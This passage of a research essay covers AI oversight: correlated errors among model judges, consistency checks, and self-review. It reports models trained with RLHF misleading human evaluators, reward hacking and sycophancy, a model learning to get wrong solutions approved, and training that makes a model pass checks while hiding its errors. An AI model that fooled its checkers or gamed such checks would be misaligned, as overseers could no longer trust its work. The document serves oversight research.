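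They did not repeat the human evaluations. Their criticism therefore casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such misleading models, but not on the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the models Wen and colleagues trained. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also supports the broader concern. It found that RLHF raised satisfaction ratings but also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. The study measured the models' language and did not test whether it fooled anyone.

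### Would neutral rewording help?

If style makes a wrong answer convincing, a checker could have another model rewrite the answer plainly. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues tested this, but how the evaluators were misled suggests what rewriting could achieve.

Suppose a model writes, "As the 2019 audit conclusively demonstrated, 94% of branches complied, so the policy was clearly a success." A neutral version might be, "The 2019 audit found that 94% of branches complied. The policy was a success." Without "conclusively" and "clearly", a reader may notice that compliance doesn't prove success. But if the model invented the audit, the neutral version is just as false, and the reader still has to look for the audit to find out.

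Code may leave more room for such changes. One faulty program written before RLHF had a separate function for its main check, which made the mistake easy to locate. Programs written after RLHF had fewer separate functions and more complicated nesting. A tool could split a program into smaller functions while preserving its behavior, including its faults. An experiment could test whether this helps reviewers find them.

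Some studies have tested the opposite change, adding doubt to an answer. Villavicencio and colleagues cite research in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well. But Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence percentage when their simulated AI was unsure.

An experimenter could test neutral rewording by giving evaluators right and wrong answers in their original and plain forms, and counting how many of each they accepted.

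### Checking answers to one's own prompts

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the question. Studies of people checking answers to their own prompts are hard to find, and having written the prompt could help or hinder their checking. They know what they wanted, so they may notice a missing requirement that a stranger would overlook, but they may also have put a mistake into the prompt.

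Suppose a manager asks a model to explain why an advertising campaign in March raised sales, when sales had already started rising in February. The model may accept the premise and give a fluent explanation. Answering the question before reading the model's explanation would not help the manager, because both answers would rest on the same mistake. Asking what the explanation assumes, as Ghosh and colleagues did, has a better chance of exposing the mistake, although their participants worked on set tasks.

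### What the extra checking costs

Answering before seeing the AI's output takes time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference in time per case was not significant in the initial analysis. After the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the procedure, those who answered first took about 15% longer per case than those who saw the AI first (723 seconds versus 631).

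As with proofreading methods, popularity is a poor guide to what works. Participants in the meal experiment rated the forcing designs as more complex, but did not like or trust them significantly less. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful than the question about assumptions, but the question about assumptions worked better.

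Whether the rejected good advice is an acceptable price depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing gained about 19 points on questions the AI got wrong and cost about 5 on those it got right. If *q* is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, the net change in accuracy is

19*q* − 5(1 − *q*)

This is positive only when *q* is above about 21%. The threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages and the overall difference was not significant. It also weights all mistakes equally.

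### Borrowing techniques from proofreading

Most proofreading experiments used texts that their participants hadn't written, so in one respect the results apply more directly to AI output than to an author's own draft. Reading aloud should help someone find a wrong or missing word in a chatbot's report about as well as in a colleague's. However, fluent models make few mistakes of that kind, and a false statement can sound natural. There is even less reason to wait two weeks before checking an AI's answer, because the reader has no memory of writing it that needs to fade.

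## What can these methods add to the oversight of very capable AI?

Changing how work looks can help a checker use knowledge it already has, but can't supply knowledge it lacks. As models improve, more of their remaining errors may come from missing knowledge, so defamiliarization may help less. Transformations can also reveal errors when nobody knows the right answer, because a model that gives incompatible answers to two versions of a question must have got at least one wrong. But this check misses errors that a model makes consistently, and training a model to be consistent can hide errors the check would have found.

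### Three causes of missed errors

A checker may overlook an error that it knows enough to recognize, as when a proofreader misses a repeated "the". It may lack the necessary knowledge, like a reviewer who doesn't know a drug's maximum safe dose. Or it may notice the error but not report it, and changing the page's appearance gives it no particular reason to report it.

Defamiliarization mainly helps a model catch errors it overlooked, not errors it lacks the knowledge to recognize. The two are not always easy to tell apart. For example, a model may miss a wrong birthplace in a long draft but give the right one when asked directly. This is an overlooked error, because the model knows the birthplace and a different presentation can bring that knowledge out.

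The value of a second, defamiliarized check therefore depends on why the first check missed errors. Suppose the first check of a large collection of documents missed 100 errors. The second check finds half of the errors that the first overlooked and none of those it missed for other reasons, and it raises 20 false alarms. The table shows the results under two assumed mixes of causes.

| | Mostly overlooked | Mostly missing knowledge |
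|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 70 | 10 |
| Checker lacks the knowledge | 20 | 80 |
| Seen but not reported | 10 | 10 |
| Errors the second check finds | 35 | 5 |
| Precision of the second check | 64% | 20% |

The technique works equally well on overlooked errors in both columns, but in the second column four out of five reports are false alarms. Someone who tests it on simple planted errors may see results like those in the first column and then use it on work that resembles the second. The second column is probably closer to the situation of the three small models that corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own earlier mistakes.

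A developer could collect errors that a model missed and estimate how many it had the knowledge to catch by asking it a direct question about each, such as "What is the percentage increase from 2% to 3%?" If the model answers correctly, it probably had the knowledge. If it answers correctly only after reading a reference work, it probably didn't. The question should not reveal that the draft contains a mistake, because the model might then reject the draft's claim without knowing why it is wrong.

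### How often models make the same mistake

A second model can fill gaps in the first model's knowledge only if it doesn't have the same gaps. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

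| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. But a checker that finds the same wrong answer tempting as the author did will still approve it.

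Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but the difference was only about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after accounting for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others. The model acting as judge accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The same problem would arise if a developer used an older model's answers to grade a more capable one.

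Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure, CAPA, is

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. On questions with four options, it is about 81.3% for the two models above. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. A CAPA of zero means they agree no more often than unrelated models would. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

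The researchers had nine models judge answers from other models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after they controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

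Goel and colleagues found that, across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. They compared models only with those from other developers, so shared ownership doesn't explain the trend. Errors in the answer key might explain part of it, since two very accurate models would both be marked wrong for giving the correct answer where the key is wrong. Even so, the trend is worrying for oversight, because people will rely more on AI checkers as errors become harder for people to find.

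### Panels of models

Research from 2026 suggests that adding more models to a panel does little to solve this problem. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth with the formula

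Effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge could reasonably disagree with most people. But voting also had little practical benefit, since it did only slightly better than the panel's best member or did worse. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same with 15 models on legal questions. The first three rows of the table are from Kohli.

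| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 84.3% | 90.5% |

This comparison favours the single model, because the researchers used the answer key to identify the best one. Someone without a key might pick a worse model, in which case a vote could do better. In the legal test, at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but voting didn't show which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

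No method of choosing among several models' answers can help when all the answers are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). Choosing among their answers could therefore get at most 94.8% of the 330 problems right. The average correlation between pairs of models implied a shared failure rate of only about 2%, so pairwise comparisons can make a large group of models look safer than it is.

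Choosing models from different providers may not help much either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers had about as many correlated errors as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automated judge.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may bring only a small benefit. If two checkers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

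*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate checkers.

| Each checker accepts | Correlation | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of false claims | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |
| 20% | 1 | 20.0% |

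Reducing the correlation between two checkers' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 helps less here than reducing each checker's error rate from 20% to 15%. In tests of 15 open models, researchers read each model's verdicts from its internal activations. By one method, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). By another method, the share was higher for different families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

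This fits Song's experiment, where pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer.

### A second look by the same model

A model that reviews the same work in several forms is even less like a panel of independent reviewers. Suppose a model checks a set of false claims. It lacks the knowledge to judge 15% of them and accepts those however they are worded. For another 10%, each new wording gives it an even chance of noticing the problem. It always rejects the remaining 75%.

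| Versions checked | False claims accepted every time | If the checks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 4% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 0.8% |
| 10 | Just over 15% | Almost 0% |

In Gorbett's formula, the first two checks have a correlation of about 0.84. The second version is still useful because it exposes one in eight of the errors the first missed. But ten approvals are hardly better evidence than three, and every extra version adds to the risk that the model will reject a true claim.

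A different model could reduce the 15% if it has some of the missing knowledge. A reference work, a calculation or an experiment could also reduce it.

### Consistency checks without known answers

When nobody knows which claims are false, a model's answers can still be checked against each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes doing this with rules that connect the correct answers to different questions. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, we know before the tournament that at least one forecast is wrong.

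One study tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than people do. It evaluates positions on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating a board without pawns should not change the evaluation if castling is impossible. Playing the only legal move should not change it either, because the player has no choice.

| Change | Positions | Evaluation changed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
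|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the program's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Exchanging White's and Black's situations | 400,000 | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one position, the program gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance. An amateur who doesn't know which move was best can still see that the two evaluations can't both be right.

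When the program searched eight times as many continuations, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. In another test, an algorithm that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many large ones as random sampling did. A program may therefore pass many random checks and still have serious faults.

The researchers also tested GPT-4's forecasts of future events, then tried to make the model more consistent by telling it to consider the opposite of each question before answering. The table shows how often it seriously broke each of three rules.

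| Rule | Original prompt | Told to consider the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instruction helped with the rule it targeted but not with the others. The increases in the last two rows are only five failures each, so they could be due to chance.

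In a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues treated a model's forecasts as betting odds. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both and make a profit whoever won. The guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but this depended on the rule used to measure consistency. For one rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts became more consistent with those rules but not reliably more accurate.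 A forecaster that answers "50%" to every question would pass several of the checks, even though its answers would be uninformative.

### What a contradiction proves

Gorbett and colleagues use pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." The table shows what someone who couldn't do the arithmetic would learn from a model's verdicts.

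| "Smaller" | "Larger" | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | At least one verdict is wrong |
| Rejects | Rejects | At least one verdict is wrong |
| Accepts | Rejects | The verdicts are consistent |
| Rejects | Accepts | The verdicts are consistent |

The last row is completely wrong, but to this observer it looks just as good as the row above it. Two models can also agree on errors that the observer can't detect. If both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and both also accept the true statement in 6 of those, the contradictions reveal 6 shared errors but not the other 4.

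Gorbett and colleagues used such contradictions to calculate a minimum rate of shared error without an answer key. On three sets of questions, typically 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Using the contradictions alone, the researchers could prove an error rate of only 2% to 11%.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, gave six models logic problems and then logically equivalent versions of them. For instance, "All birds can fly" can become "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." The table shows GPT-5.2's results on 3,091 pairs of problems, calculated from the published rates.

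| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers consistent | 56.8% | 16.4% |
| Answers inconsistent | 16.5% | 10.3% |

The check caught 38% of the wrong first answers (10.3 out of 26.7), and 38% of the first answers it flagged were wrong (10.3 out of 26.8). In most of the contradictions, the first answer was right and the model got the new version wrong. If answers had been picked at random, 27% would have been wrong, so the check helped, but replacing every inconsistent first answer would have discarded more right answers than wrong ones.

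Bad rewording didn't cause the low precision. The researchers audited 360 contradictions across the six models and attributed only five to a faulty rewording or a misread answer. Contradictions are therefore best used to choose which answers experts check with their limited time, as long as nobody treats the remaining answers as verified.

### Self-critique, debate and splitting up tasks

Researchers have proposed several other ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Defamiliarization could be added to each, but the gains described below are predicted from how the methods work, not measured in experiments.

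In self-critique, a model reviews and revises its own answer. Self-critique would gain the most from starting a fresh context or presenting the answer as someone else's, because ordinary self-critique exposes the model to self-attribution bias. The revised answer would still contain errors that the model doesn't know enough to correct.

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Each side already has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case, so telling the debaters that someone else wrote the work might add little. The judge could gain more from reading the arguments in both orders, or from having a third model reword them neutrally. But if both debaters accept the same false claim, it might go unchallenged. Chen's limit also applies to any debate that ends by choosing one of the models'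 original answers.

Splitting a task into parts already removes most of the surrounding context, so isolating the parts further would add little. Regrouping them, for example by listing together all of a report's statements about patient numbers, could help more, because it can expose errors in how the parts relate that reviewers who each check only one part would miss.

To test these combinations fairly, researchers would need to spend the same amount of computing on the version without a transformation. Otherwise, any gain might come from the extra review.

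### Training a model to pass the check

A transformation that exposes errors today may stop doing so if developers reward the model for passing the check. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. Rewording the questions exposes 8 of these errors, and people correct them, leaving 12. The developer then trains the model to give the same answer to both versions of each question. Of the 8 questions on which it used to contradict itself, it now gets 4 right in both versions and 4 wrong in both. This leaves 16 errors, none of which rewording exposes.

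| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 16 |
| Exposed by rewording | 8 | 0 |
| Left after people correct the exposed errors | 12 | 16 |

The model has become more accurate, but the combination of model and check has become worse. Zhou and colleagues found something similar when they gave GPT-5.2 worked examples in the prompt, without any training. Contradictions fell from 26.8% to 18.6% of pairs, while pairs with two consistent wrong answers rose from 16.4% to 18.2%. The share of pairs in which the model answered both versions correctly also rose, from 56.8% to 63.3%.

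Strong training for consistency can do much more damage. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a small maths model solve each problem 32 times and rewarded every solution that reached its most common answer. The model never saw the correct answers. At first this worked well, and with two of the three training sets, the model's peak accuracy on new problems matched that of a model trained on correct answers.

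On the third set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to give almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward, because a model that always answers "0" gives matching answers every time it attempts a problem. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the most common answer eventually makes the model certain to give its most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right.

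*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an example of this collapse. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, a model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a wheel. The model could still do the calculation, but training had taught it not to use the result.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on its own evaluations learned to get wrong solutions approved, much as Wen's models had learned to convince people. Supplying the correct answers for 1% of the training prompts prevented this. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training.

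Training for consistency can also strengthen bad behavior. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven methods on 108 models that they had deliberately given faults. The methods generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but usually increased sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer). Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of training runs, depending on the method.

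Africa and Mani suggest that pressure to be consistent removes unstable faults and reinforces stable ones. For example, a model that agrees with users however they phrase a question is already consistent. However, training the model on its own outputs, without selecting the more consistent ones, accounted for much of the reduction in other faults. Even *Position* (2026), which favours training models to be self-consistent, warns that consistent behavior doesn't guarantee honesty.

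Developers could keep some transformations out of training and use them only for testing. In the forecasting experiments, making forecasts obey one rule did not reliably make them obey others, which suggests that a check the model hasn't practised could remain informative. But those experiments changed prompts or adjusted forecasts, so they don't show what would happen after extensive training.

### Self-review in AI laboratories

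AI labs already use forms of self-review in training. Africa and Mani cite Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model critiques and revises its own answers. They also note that several developers automatically select among a model's answers.

Documents from AI laboratories in 2026 give mixed evidence on self-review in finished systems. Google DeepMind built Aletheia around a separate verifier, but experts still found fundamental flaws in most of the Erdős solutions they could assess. OpenAI warned of possible problems in the mathematical results it had not formalized. Both companies supplemented the model's own approval with checks by experts or a proof checker.

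Aletheia's record is especially informative because it comes from the system's real mistakes. Many tests of AI reviewers instead use a fixed set of errors, often from other models. Khullar and colleagues warn that such off-policy tests often miss self-attribution bias, so they can make self-monitoring look substantially more reliable than it is.

A laboratory that plans to let a coding model approve its own changes should therefore have the model write code as usual and review it in the same conversation, then compare the model's verdicts with the results of thorough tests. Having the model review the same code in a fresh session would show how much the conversation affects its verdicts. The test set should contain sound changes as well as faulty ones, so that a model can't do well by rejecting everything.

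Such tests take a lot of work because a good model makes few mistakes. If 2% of its changes are faulty, a laboratory needs about 5,000 changes to collect 100 real errors, and someone has to find those errors without relying on the model. The laboratory also has to repeat the work for each new model, whose mistakes may be different. Planting errors is an easier way to compare early designs, but it can't show how often the finished system will approve its own mistakes.
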